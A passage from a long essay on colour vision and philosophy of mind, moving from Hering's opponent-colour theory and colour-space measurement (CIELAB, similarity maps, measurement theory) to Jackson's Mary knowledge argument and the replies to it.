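Hering's theory is about the nervous system as well as appearances. In 1957 Hurvich and Jameson cited the physiologist Ragnar Granit, who saw a "belated vindication of Hering's view" in recordings from nerve cells. In the following decade physiologists found cells between the eye and the cortex that some wavelengths excite and others suppress. These cells looked very much like Hering's opposed processes, and many textbooks still present them that way.

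But the cells compare signals from the cones, and these comparisons do not line up with the unique hues. One group weighs the L cones against the M cones, and another weighs the S cones against L and M together. *Tuning of cortical color mechanisms revealed using steady-state visually evoked potentials* (Rozman, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the two signals as running from teal to red and from violet to lime. If the cells were Hering's processes, pure yellow should lie on an axis of a chart that plots one comparison against the other. *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* (2024) places it at about 310 degrees, roughly midway between two axes. *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* (2023) says that the wavelengths of the unique hues match "only roughly" those that silence one group of cells.

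Defenders of Hering can reply that the cortex recombines these signals into red-green and yellow-blue ones, as Abramov and colleagues suppose, though nobody has yet found where. A more radical reply is that there is nothing to find, because the four hues owe their status to how people use and teach colour words. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, tried to test this among the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon. Their language has a word close to "red" (*jaines*) and one for green (*shandyes*), but no generally agreed word for yellow.

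The researchers showed 58 Tsimane' and 21 English speakers a set of coloured chips running from red through orange, yellow and brown to green, and asked for the one that was least red and least green. Nearly all the English speakers chose a yellow. The Tsimane' chose chips from all over the set. Those who also spoke Spanish, and so had a word for yellow, varied just as much. But the two groups largely agreed on what red and green were. For example, 96 per cent of the Tsimane' and 71 per cent of the English speakers chose the same chip as their example of red.

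I don't think this refutes Hering's claim about appearances, because the question has two readings. An orange chip is not red, in the sense that "red" is the wrong name for it, but it looks reddish. A participant who was thinking about names could reasonably pick orange, and the follow-up question ("Is this chip red?") would not have revealed the misunderstanding. But English speakers faced the same ambiguity and still agreed on yellow, so the experiment does count against the idea that everyone finds the task as natural as Hurvich and Jameson did.

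Newer results have not settled the matter. Rozman and colleagues measured electrical responses from people's scalps and found cortical mechanisms tuned to many directions in colour space, not just to two pairs of opposites. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025) undermines evidence often cited for Hering's theory. People described the afterimage of red as blue, where the theory predicts green. They described the afterimage of yellow as purple rather than blue, of green as purple or pink rather than red, and of blue as orange or brown rather than yellow. These hues were close to those expected if the cones had simply become less sensitive to the colour shown. However, Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding*, found that early responses in the visual cortex are larger for differences around yellow, where hue also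 appears to change fastest. Some features of how colours look may therefore arise early in the cortex, though this does not single out four hues.

All these researchers judge the physiology against descriptions of appearance. They count it as a problem for a cell that it falls silent at a slightly greenish yellow, and only people's reports show that the yellow is greenish. If Hering was wrong about the nervous system, it is still true that people do not normally see reddish greens, and a better theory will have to explain why. (The philosopher C. L. Hardin later hoped that such explanations would narrow the explanatory gap.)

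### Could the words go once the curves exist?

Someone might accept that Hurvich and Jameson needed the word "reddish" and still regard it as scaffolding, which scientists can take down now that they have the curves. There is a good argument for this. If redness is a weighted sum of the cone responses, then

redness = w<sub>L</sub>L + w<sub>M</sub>M + w<sub>S</sub>S

where the *w*s are the weights, some of them negative. For any light that looks neither reddish nor greenish, the sum is zero. A person's unique yellow and unique blue therefore supply two equations, which are enough to fix the ratios of the three weights. All that remains is to choose a unit and to decide which sign stands for red. Hurvich and Jameson used this kind of reasoning to derive curves for people who had only ever matched colours, by assuming where their unique hues lay. A long series of judgements about redness shrinks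 to two.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues replaced the observer with artificial networks so simple that their output was identical to their input. A computer adjusted the amounts of the four cancelling lights until each test light came as close as possible to grey. The resulting curves closely resembled Hurvich and Jameson's, whether the networks represented colours by cone responses, by the red, green and blue values of a screen, or by opponent signals. The experiment shows that the shape of the curves is not evidence for opponent processes in the brain. But the networks produced human-like curves only when the cancelling lights were close to the ones Hurvich and Jameson had used, and the curves differed more as the lights moved further from these. The original lights worked because they lay in the directions of the unique hues, which people had identified by looking.

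So the calculation still requires the two judgements. For an average observer they are already on record, so a paint manufacturer can calculate whether a new pigment will look reddish to most customers without asking anybody. For a particular person, someone has to ask, because unique green varies from person to person. Neuroscientists might one day find a brain response that vanishes at exactly the lights each person calls pure yellow and pure blue, and they could record it instead of asking. But they would have identified that response by its agreement with what people said, as with Carnap's law for "sees yellow".

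People now let thermometers overrule their sense of touch. A cellar that feels warm in winter and cool in summer may be at the same temperature all year. This isn't a precedent for dropping colour words, because a formula for redness can't overrule the observer in the same way. If the formula gives zero and a rested, practised observer still sees a trace of red in the light, the formula is wrong for that observer. Observers do make mistakes, and their standards drifted a little from day to day in Larimer and colleagues' study, but the remedy was to average more judgements by the same person.

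The most ambitious attempt to do without colour words, by Berthier and colleagues, leads to a similar result. They want to replace the CIE's definitions with mathematical ones borrowed from quantum theory. The latest version, *An Operational Quantum Information Framework for Experimental Studies on Color Perception* (Leporini, Provenzi and Berthier, 2025), represents the hue and vividness of a light by a point in a disk, with grey at the centre. Red lies opposite green, and yellow opposite blue, on two diameters at right angles. The geometry doesn't determine which diameter is the red-green one, because a disk looks the same however one turns it. That assignment comes from Hering. The paper proposes a way to test the model but reports no tests yet.

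### More shades than names

Words also lose detail that a quantitative description can preserve. People can tell thousands of hues apart, and *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* notes that four hue names are enough to describe them all, but only as mixtures. Two neighbouring reds on a paint card may look different side by side and still both be "red with a little yellow". The philosopher Diana Raffman emphasises that memory is nearly as coarse as language. Someone who can see the difference between the two reds today probably won't be able to say tomorrow which one is on the kitchen wall. Three coordinates can record the exact shade and keep it indefinitely.

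Percentages narrow the gap, but few people could reliably tell 62 per cent red from 63. Hurvich and Jameson's method avoids this problem because observers judge only whether any redness or greenness is left, and people can do that much more finely than they can name what they see. Beginners in Larimer and colleagues' experiment needed steps of 5 to 10 nanometres to answer consistently. After practice, they could do so with steps of 2 to 4 nanometres, using only the words "reddish" and "greenish".

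## A map of colours made from judgements of similarity

Orange looks more like red than green does. This judgement has the same form as one about distance, such as that Oxford is nearer to London than York is. If enough judgements of this kind fit together, a scientist can draw a map, called a *colour space*, on which each colour is a point and colours that look alike lie close together. A map based on wavelengths alone would be wrong, because violet and red look fairly similar but are at opposite ends of the spectrum. Vattuone, Wachtler and Samengo (2021) conclude in *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries* that researchers have to find the geometry of colour space from people's behaviour.

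### From triads to distances

One way to collect the judgements is to show people three colours at a time. An experimenter presents red, orange and green and asks which of the other two looks more like the red. The answer "orange" puts one constraint on the map:

d(red, orange) < d(red, green)

where d is distance. Experimenters can also ask for ratings, for instance from 1 (very different) to 7 (almost the same). Ratings are quicker to collect, but one person's 5 may be another person's 3, whereas a triad requires only a choice.

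Zimnicki and Rogers collected triad judgements for 58 colours. Each colour can serve as the reference for 1,596 pairs of the others, which makes 92,568 possible triads. A map in three dimensions has only 58 × 3 = 174 coordinates. In *multidimensional scaling*, a computer looks for coordinates that agree with as many of the judgements as possible. It may not find a good set, because some judgements can't all be satisfied together. For example, no map can fit the judgements of someone who says that A is more like B than C, B is more like C than A, and C is more like A than B. Zimnicki and Rogers made a separate map for each participant and tested it on judgements they had left out when making it. A participant's own map predicted these better than other people's maps did.

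A different method is to count *just-noticeable differences*, the smallest differences that a person can detect with some fixed reliability, often 75 per cent of the time. The experimenter starts at red, shifts the colour towards orange until the viewer notices a change, and starts again from there. The distance between two colours is the number of steps from one to the other. But a viewer may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and yet see that A differs from C, so looking the same isn't enough to put two lights at the same point on the map. *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2024) describes a stricter test proposed by the philosopher Austen Clark. Two lights have the same colour quality only if a person can't tell them apart and there is no third light that the person can tell from one but not from the other.

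### Munsell's chips and the CIELAB formula

The American painter Albert Munsell made an early map by hand in the first years of the twentieth century. His atlas arranged painted chips by hue, lightness and vividness, with steps between neighbours meant to look equal. In 1942 the physicist David MacAdam measured how much an observer's matches scattered around each of 25 colours. Plotted on the CIE's standard chart, the scatter formed ellipses of very different sizes, so equal distances on that chart don't represent equal visible differences. *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues, 2026) traces CIELAB, a system from 1976, to attempts both to turn such ellipses into circles and to space Munsell's chips evenly.

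CIELAB gives each colour three coordinates. L\* is the lightness scale from 0 to 100 that colour scientists fitted to people's judgements. The other two also use cube roots of the totals X, Y and Z from the 1931 table, each divided by its value for a white reference:

a\* = 500 × (∛(X/Xₙ) − ∛(Y/Yₙ))

b\* = 200 × (∛(Y/Yₙ) − ∛(Z/Zₙ))

Reddish colours have a positive a\* and greenish ones a negative a\*. Yellowish colours have a positive b\* and bluish ones a negative b\*. (Very dark colours need a slightly different formula.) The difference between two colours, ΔE, is the straight-line distance:

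ΔE = √(ΔL\*² + Δa\*² + Δb\*²)

The orange and the green below come from an experiment by Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025), reported in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*. The red is the purest red a standard computer screen can show.

| Colour | L\* | a\* | b\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 53.2 | 80.1 | 67.2 |
| Orange | 70.0 | 34.7 | 69.5 |
| Green | 70.0 | −60.0 | 30.0 |

The distance from red to orange is ΔE = √(16.8² + 45.4² + 2.3²) ≈ 48. The distance from red to green is ΔE = √(16.8² + 140.1² + 37.2²) ≈ 146. The inequality 48 < 146 now expresses the judgement that orange looks more like red than green does.

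The numbers also suggest that green is three times as different from red as orange is, but nobody made that judgement. Brainard (2022), in *Proximity matters*, points out that CIELAB's designers wanted to predict small differences, such as whether a customer will notice that a new batch of paint doesn't match the old one. Psychologists have widely used CIELAB for large differences too, which he calls reasonable but "not secure". The current standard, CIEDE2000, corrects the distances with weights for lightness, vividness and hue, but Koenderink and colleagues regard it as a formula for differences between nearby colours rather than a geometry of the whole space.

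### Which features of the numbers mean anything

Measurement theory offers a way to decide whether "three times as different" means anything. David Krantz, whose theorem about redness Larimer and colleagues tested, set the theory out with R. Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). They begin with a relation that people can judge without numbers, such as "looks at least as light as". A *representation theorem* gives conditions under which numbers can match the relation. A *uniqueness theorem* specifies which changes to the numbers preserve the match. A feature of the numbers is meaningful only if none of those changes alters it.

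If people can say which of any two greys is at least as light, and if A is at least as light as C whenever A is at least as light as B and B at least as light as C, then we can number five greys that differ in lightness. Each grey gets the number of greys in the set that are no lighter than it, including itself, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 if no two look equally light. The numbers 1, 10, 11, 500 and 501 would represent the judgements just as well, because only the order of the numbers has meaning on such an *ordinal scale*.

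People can also compare the *steps* between greys. Suppose the step from A to B looks at least as large as the step from A′ to B′, and the step from B to C at least as large as the step from B′ to C′. The whole step from A to C must then look at least as large as the one from A′ to C′. If judgements meet this condition and a few technical ones (the series of greys has to be fine enough, for example), there are numbers f such that

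f(B) − f(A) ≥ f(D) − f(C) exactly when the step from A to B looks at least as large as the step from C to D.

The only change we can still make to the numbers is to multiply them all by a positive constant and then add another constant. A scale with this property is an *interval scale*, like temperature in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C are 50, 68 and 86 °F. Twenty is twice ten, but 68 isn't twice 50, so calling one day twice as hot as another is meaningless on these scales. But the rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice the rise from 10 to 20 °C in either unit.

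On a *ratio scale*, such as length, only the unit is arbitrary, so "twice as long" is meaningful. The amounts of green light that cancel redness form a ratio scale, at least for observers whose judgements are additive in the way Krantz's theorem requires.

A colour map must preserve the relation "A and B look at least as different as C and D". Richard Beals, Krantz and Tversky published conditions for this case in 1968. The main one resembles the condition for greys, applied along paths of intermediate colours. If people's comparisons meet the conditions, those comparisons determine every distance on the map once we choose a unit. "Three times as different" would then have a meaning, though only through a great many comparisons. The coordinates are more arbitrary than the distances, because we can slide, turn or flip the whole map without changing any distance.

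*Categorical colour geometry* (2019) explains that the laws of colour matching alone let a scientist compare the sizes of two colour differences only if they run in parallel directions. A scientist could calculate from Wright's and Guild's data that one step towards red is twice as large as another, but not whether a step towards red is larger than a step towards blue.

Measurement theory also makes Schlick's warning about arbitrary numbering more precise. Numbering paint chips in the order they came out of the box represents no relation among the colours, and numbering them by lightness represents only their order from dark to light.

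### Fechner's steps

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, claimed in 1860 that he could measure sensations. He started from a finding of Ernst Weber's, that a just-noticeable increase is a roughly constant fraction of what is already there. If the fraction for brightness is 2 per cent, it takes 35 steps to double the intensity of a light, since 1.02³⁵ ≈ 2. It takes 35 steps from 1 unit to 2 and another 35 from 2 to 4. Fechner assumed that every step adds the same amount of sensation, so that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity:

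S = c × log(I/I₀)

where I₀ is the faintest visible light and c sets the unit. Weber's finding concerns only which lights people can tell apart. That all the steps feel equally large, and that a large difference is the sum of the small ones within it, are further assumptions. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) describes the second as a classical view that is still under investigation.

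Critics objected that sensations have no magnitude. A metre contains a hundred centimetres, but William James argued in 1890 that the feeling of scarlet doesn't contain the feeling of pink as a part. Henri Bergson had made a similar argument the year before. They were right that sensations aren't made of smaller sensations, so we can't measure them as we measure a plank, by laying smaller units end to end. But a temperature of 30 degrees doesn't contain one of 10 degrees either, and we can still measure temperature on an interval scale. For sensations, such a scale requires only that people can compare differences and that their comparisons are consistent.

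Whether judgements of similarity fit such a geometry may depend on what people attend to. In *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, Ennis and Zaidi (2019) had people set the colour that looked midway between two others. By Pierre Varignon's theorem, the midpoints of the sides of any four-sided figure form a parallelogram, whose diagonals cut each other in half. So if four colours are the corners of a figure in such a geometry, the colour midway between one pair of opposite midpoints should match the colour midway between the other pair. Ennis and Zaidi found that the geometry depended on how people thought about the colours while judging their similarity.

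### Do small differences add up to large ones?

The mathematician Bernhard Riemann mentioned colour in the 1854 lecture that founded the geometry named after him. In a *Riemannian* space the scale can vary from place to place, as it does on a map of hilly country, but the distance between two points is always the length of the shortest path between them. Hermann von Helmholtz and Erwin Schrödinger built models of colour on this idea. It implies that if B lies on the shortest path from A to C, then

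d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C).

Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, tested this equation with greys. Participants recruited online saw three greys in a row and chose the outer one that looked more different from the middle one. The middle grey had a lightness of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70. One outer grey was darker and the other lighter, each by up to 30 units, and the two differences were 2.5, 5 or 10 units apart. These combinations gave 320 triads of greys. Each participant saw at most 70 triads, and each triad received between 200 and 350 responses.

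If small differences add up to large ones, and the lightness scale is right, people should find a triad with differences of 5 and 7.5 units as easy as one with differences of 25 and 27.5, because the gap is 2.5 units in both. But a large difference looked smaller than the sum of the small ones within it, which the researchers call *diminishing returns*. If, for illustration, the perceived difference were the square root of the distance on the map, two neighbouring differences of 4 units would each look like 2, but the combined difference of 8 would look like 2.8 rather than 4. A model that allowed for this shrinkage predicted people's choices substantially better than one that didn't, even when the researchers adjusted the spacing of the lightness scale to fit the data.

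Brainard found the test compelling but noted two gaps. The researchers assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys, and they pooled answers from many people, though each person's colour space might be Riemannian. They also had no control over people's screens, so Stark, Turton and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 34 students at a calibrated monitor, in *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*. The students chose the outer grey with the larger CIELAB difference 74 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent online, and the shrinkage followed almost the same curve. On its own, the repeat is weaker evidence, because allowing for shrinkage raised the share of correctly predicted choices only from 65.1 to 66.4 per cent, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061).

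In a 2022 statement from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bujack suggested that one might keep the old geometry and add a function that shortens long distances. The 2025 experiment by Stark, Turton and Bujack counts against using a single such function. It tested 755 participants on two lines through colour space, from green to pink and from blue to orange. Differences shrank along both lines, but a function fitted to one predicted choices on the other less well.

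The result leaves open whether an additive map could fit people's choices. In the researchers' model, shrinking the differences affects how reliably people can tell which of two is larger, but never changes which one is larger. So an additive map might still get every comparison right and fail only to predict which ones people find hard. The analysis also assumes that people's judgements vary randomly by the same amount for large differences as for small ones. If judgements of large differences vary more, people would make more mistakes about them even if the differences added up perfectly. Fechner's critics could have made the same objection to his steps, since how easily people can tell two things apart need not show how different they look.

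Another oddity is that in both follow-up experiments, participants learned after each triad whether they had chosen "correctly". They were asked which colour looked more different, so "correct" presumably meant that their choice agreed with the formula.

The method does not automatically produce shrinkage. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022) applied it to an older experiment on how steeply a textured surface seems to slant, and found that the differences in apparent slant did add up.

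Koenderink and colleagues avoided the problem of adding up small differences by measuring moderate ones directly. For each of 35 colours, eight observers, four of them the authors, adjusted a central disk until it looked "notably qualitatively different" from the ring around it. These differences were about ten times larger than just-noticeable ones. The observers did this along seven lines through each colour in colour space, and the researchers summarised the results for each colour as an ellipsoid, which takes six numbers to describe. So 35 × 6 = 210 numbers summarise one person's judgements, and from these one can estimate the ellipsoid around any colour in between. The observers' results were very consistent, apart from an overall factor for how large a difference each person required.

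### What in the experience matches the mathematics

A map can fit people's judgements and still have features that match nothing in their experience. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, observe that earlier authors usually required only that a structure's points stand for qualities and that its axioms hold. This requirement is too easy to satisfy. If a set of distances meets it, so do the same distances multiplied by seven. One can even give the same set of colours two incompatible structures without considering how any of the colours looks.

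They also require that something in the experience changes exactly when the mathematical relation breaks. Suppose someone sees a red, a green and an orange chip, and experiences the green chip as less similar to the red one than the orange chip is. If the green and orange chips swap colours, the relation no longer holds between the chips in those two places, and the person no longer experiences the formerly green chip as the less similar one. If the green chip instead turns slightly bluish, the relation still holds and the person still experiences that chip as the less similar one.

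To state this formally, let A(e) be the set of *aspects* of an experience e, such as its colour qualities and experienced similarities, and let A be the set of all aspects of all the person's experiences. A mathematical structure S consists of one or more sets, its *domains*, together with relations or functions on them. A *variation* v takes aspects of one experience e to aspects of another, e′, and may leave some out. S is a mathematical structure of conscious experience if and only if:

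1. every domain of S is a subset of A;
2. for every relation or function R in S, there is an aspect a in A such that, for all variations v and all items b₁, …, bₘ that R relates, v fails to preserve R for b₁, …, bₘ if and only if v changes a relative to b₁, …, bₘ.

A variation v changes a *relative to* b₁, …, bₘ if a held of them before the variation but does not hold of v(b₁), …, v(bₘ) after it. In the example, R is "less similar to this red than", its domain is a set of colour qualities, and a is the experience of being less similar. Kleiner and Ludwig prove that this relation passes. They assume that it is transitive, which they say only experiments can establish.

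Distances are harder to justify. Kleiner argues that nobody experiences two colours as a certain number of steps apart, and that when Clark turned an ordering of similarities into distances, he could appeal only to mathematical convenience. The objection is fair for a few dozen colours, since many slightly different maps would fit the same judgements. It is weaker if people's comparisons cover a fine enough range of colours and meet the conditions of Beals, Krantz and Tversky, because the comparisons would then determine the distances up to a choice of unit, even though no single experience has a number in it.

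Kleiner also warns against assuming that the map of experiences must match a map of brain states. A *structure-preserving map* would pair each colour experience with a brain state so that the relations among the experiences also hold among the states. Researchers could then search the brain for a pattern with the same structure. But they need to know both structures beforehand. If they know only how similar the experiences are, they can call two brain states "similar" whenever the corresponding experiences are, and the match is trivial. Kleiner adds that pairing experiences with brain states doesn't explain why the experiences have this structure or predict what would happen if the brain were different. He compares the situation to a computer game, whose code produces a landscape without resembling it.

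This second point seems too strong. Suppose neuroscientists found a law that two colours look more alike the more similar the firing patterns they cause in some area of the cortex. They could then predict that a drug which made two patterns more similar would make the colours look more alike. But to state the law, they would have to specify which measure of similarity between patterns to use, and they could find that out only by comparing the patterns with people's judgements.

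If the colour names on one of Zimnicki and Rogers' maps were replaced by the numerals 1 to 58, someone who had never seen any of the colours could still use a ruler to work out whether 12 looks more like 5 than 40 does. As far as the map is accurate, it can replace every comparison that went into it and predict others that nobody has made. But this person couldn't learn from the measurements that 5 is red. Whether the distances still determine how 5 looks depends partly on whether another colour could take its place without changing any of them.

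## Mary, the scientist who has never seen red

A person who had never seen a colour could study the cone sensitivities, the cancellation curves and a colour map labelled with numbers instead of names, and still, it seems, not know how red looks. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson based the best-known argument against physicalism on this idea. He was then a dualist, someone who believes that the mind has properties that physics leaves out. Garvey reports in *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* (2011) that the psychology department at Monash University asked Jackson, as one of the few dualists left, to explain his view in a lunchtime talk.

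The talk became Jackson's (1982) paper *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. In it, he conceded that his usual reason for dualism, that nothing physical captures the smell of a rose, would persuade only people who already agreed with him. He wanted premises that physicalists would find hard to deny, and he drew them from two stories about colour.

### Fred's tomatoes and Mary's room

Jackson imagines a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two roughly equal heaps. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, he sorts them into the same two heaps again. He says they come in two colours, which he calls red₁ and red₂, and that these look as different to him as yellow and blue do. Scientists find that his eyes separate two groups of long wavelengths that other people's eyes treat alike. Jackson concludes that Fred sees a colour that nobody else can.

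Even if the scientists learned everything physical about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour, they would still want to know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons could then give other people a visual system like Fred's, many would be eager to find out. But if the scientists had already known everything about Fred, there would be nothing left to find out.

Jackson uses Mary to make the same point with ordinary colours. She is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical information about colour vision, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how the brain then makes a person's lungs and vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something about the world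 and about other people's experience of it. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there must be more to know.

Critics have pointed out that Mary might see colours in her room anyway, or that she might be unable to see them after a lifetime without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* responds by suggesting that Mary could be born without colour vision and gain it later through a medical procedure.

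Other philosophers told similar stories before Jackson. In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who can perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and to the nerves behind it, but not what it smells like, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Feigl's blind scientist, who could build the whole of natural science by touch, is another forerunner. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Mary became more famous than either because her story is harder to dismiss. A physicalist can simply insist that the archangel would know the smell, but anyone who insists that Mary already knows how red looks has to explain why she seems to find out when she leaves her room.

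### What exactly is missing

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set the argument out like this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before her release, Mary's knowledge of other people is incomplete, because she finds out something new about them when she comes out.
3. Therefore, there are truths about other people that the physical story leaves out.

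In the wide sense used here, "physical" covers completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and everything that follows from them about what causes what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it even covers the results of experiments on perception, if they can be stated without words for how things look. Mary therefore has the 1931 colour-matching table, Hurvich and Jameson's curves and the maps of similarity, with the colours labelled by letters or numerals. If physicalism is true, these and the rest of her science leave nothing out.

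Jackson's argument concerns what Mary knows, not what she can imagine. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued in 1974 that no amount of physical information tells us what it is like to be a bat, and that we cannot imagine it. People can often work out an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones, as when someone pictures a missing shade of blue from the shades next to it, but a bat is too unlike us. Jackson saw no threat to physicalism in this limit on imagination, because physicalists make no special claims about how much people can imagine. But if physicalism is true, Mary already knows what seeing red is like and does not need imagination, which Jackson described in 1986 as what people "who lack knowledge need to fall back on".

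He also distinguished the missing fact from several things that a physicalist can accept. Only Fred can know "I am the one who is seeing red₁", but the same is true of any fact a person knows about himself as himself. After the operation, other people would know how red₁ looks without becoming Fred. The fact Mary was missing is about her friends' experiences of red, not her own, since she had none before her release. While she studied her friends, their experiences of tomatoes had a feature that was obvious to them but hidden from her.

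Finally, it seems that Mary could not have worked out how red looks before seeing the tomato, however long she reasoned. Jackson's argument depends heavily on this point, but a physicalist may doubt that it matters. Chemists had to discover by experiment that water is H₂O, although many philosophers follow Saul Kripke in holding that it could not have been anything else. Nobody can deduce by reasoning alone that water covers most of the planet from the fact that H₂O does. Perhaps the physical facts likewise settle how red looks, even though nobody can deduce it from them.

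Jackson replied in 1995 that the deduction about water fails only because its premise leaves out some of the physical facts (summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If we add that H₂O fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear, has little taste and so on, the conclusion follows. Mary knows all the physical facts, so if physicalism is true, she should be able to deduce how red looks. The example helps Jackson's argument less than it seems to, because "looks clear" and "has little taste" describe how water seems to people. Mary has to derive facts of this kind, so she can't start from them as the deduction about water does.

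### An ability

Laurence Nemirow in 1980 and David Lewis in 1983 replied that Mary gains know-how rather than knowledge of a fact. Someone who has read everything about bicycles and then learns to ride one acquires a skill, not another fact about bicycles. Lewis argued that Mary likewise becomes able to remember, imagine and recognise experiences of red, and that knowing what it is like to see red consists in having these abilities.

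According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's main argument for the ability view is that the only alternative is incompatible with physicalism. On that alternative, experience gives us a special kind of information, which rules out possibilities that all the physical information leaves open. Lewis thought the ability view explains just as much and is compatible with physicalism. His argument gives physicalists a good reason to hope that the ability view is right, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks Mary's case is evidence against physicalism.

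Jackson agreed that Mary gains abilities but denied that this is all she gains. Suppose one of her television lectures was about scepticism, the view that nobody can know what goes on in another mind. When she sees the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from a single case. She seems to be wondering whether a claim about other people's experience is true. Her doubt can't be about her abilities, because they stay the same while she goes back and forth, or about whether other people's brains respond to tomatoes as hers does, because she knows all about their brains.

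The philosopher Brian Loar added a logical objection. Mary can now think, "If seeing red is like this, then it is not like that." The clause after "if" must be true or false, which an ability cannot be.

Earl Conee tried to show that people can have either the abilities or the knowledge without the other. His character Martha is extremely good at visualising shades that lie between those she has seen. She learns that cherry red, which she has never seen, is midway between burgundy red and fire red. She is able to imagine it, but until she does, she doesn't know what it looks like. A person with no visual imagination knows what green looks like while staring at something green. Lewis could reply that this person still has the ability to recognise green, but other critics have devised similar counterexamples involving recognition and memory.

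### An acquaintance

Conee proposed that Mary gains a third kind of knowledge, acquaintance, which is neither factual nor practical. He held that to know a quality by acquaintance, a person must be aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for an experience means having it. A traveller who knows every fact about a city becomes acquainted with it only on arriving. Similarly, Mary could have known every fact about how red looks before she became acquainted with it.

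This is close to Schlick's view in 1918, except that he refused to call acquaintance a kind of knowledge. It faces the difficulty Feigl raised for Schlick, that people who are acquainted with a colour go on to make claims about it. Once Mary has seen the tomato, she can judge that ripe tomatoes look like *this* to other people. That judgement is true but might have been false, and she doesn't seem to have been able to make it before.

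The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that "acquaintance" is ambiguous. If it means having the experience, everyone agrees that Mary gains it, and the reply does not address what she learns. If it means a kind of knowledge, Conee has to show that this knowledge includes no fact. Brie Gertler also objects that a dualist can explain why having an experience is the most direct way to get to know its quality, while a physicalist like Conee cannot.

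### An old fact in a new guise

Most physicalists who write about Mary accept that she gains factual knowledge but deny that the fact is new to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice and has forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he learns something, but there is no extra fact about where anyone is. On this view, Mary already knew which brain property other people have when they look at tomatoes. Once she has seen red herself, she can also think of that property as "this look", using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept.

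The recent paper *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?* defends physicalism by tracing the intuition about Mary to the way we report what people know. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet and yet apparently not know that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. The German logician Gottlob Frege made such cases famous. If reports about Mary work in the same way, "Mary did not know how red looks" can seem true even though she knew the relevant fact under another name. Jackson had anticipated this move in 1986. He said he was asking whether Mary's knowledge as a whole left any fact out, and was not assuming that people who know something under one name must know it under every other.

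The comparison with Venus also creates a problem for physicalists. The planet has two names because it has two properties, being visible in the morning and in the evening. An astronomer who knew everything about Venus would know that one planet has both. If the comparison holds, Mary's new concept also picks out the experience by one of its properties. If that property is physical, she knew about it in her room and should have been able to make the connection there. If it is not physical, physicalism is false. Loar replied that the concept needs no such property, because it picks out the experience directly, through Mary's ability to recognise it. His critics doubt that recognition captures how the look of red is present to someone who sees it.

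Whether or not Loar's answer works, these physicalists concede that Mary could never have reasoned from the physical description to the thought that tomatoes look like this.

### Marianna and the four slides

When Mary sees the tomato, she experiences a new colour and learns that it is the one other people see when they look at tomatoes. In *What Mary Couldn't Know*, Nida-Rümelin (1995) separated these two steps by imagining Marianna, who has also grown up without colours. For a psychological experiment, researchers redecorate her house with tables and walls of every colour. They don't tell her the names of the colours or let her see anything whose colour she has heard of, such as tomatoes, photographs of landscapes or her own skin. Then they show her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and ask which colour people with normal vision see when they look at the sky. Marianna has heard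 that the sky is beautiful on a summer's day, so she points to the slide that strikes her most, the red one.

If the researchers asked Marianna in words, she would still say that the sky looks blue to people, because she trusts the people who told her so. Nida-Rümelin therefore distinguishes *nonphenomenal* belief, which Marianna learned from others along with the word, from *phenomenal* belief, which requires having seen the colour. Nida-Rümelin marks the difference with subscripts. Marianna believes that the sky looks both blue<sub>np</sub> and red<sub>p</sub> to normal people. The subscripts are unnecessary in ordinary life because the two kinds of belief go together.

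Marianna can recognise, remember and imagine all four colours, and she is acquainted with each of them. But she has a false belief about the sky, which she will correct when she goes outside. It is hard to describe this correction as merely gaining an ability or becoming acquainted with a colour.

Physical information could still have corrected Marianna. Nida-Rümelin's example doesn't require her to know any neuroscience, but if she knew as much as Mary, she could measure the light from the slides, or scan her own brain, and work out that the blue slide affects her as the sky affects other people. No measurement seems to replace the earlier step, when she first saw the four colours. Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher of language, also thinks the real difficulty lies in that step.

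### Would a complete Mary be surprised?

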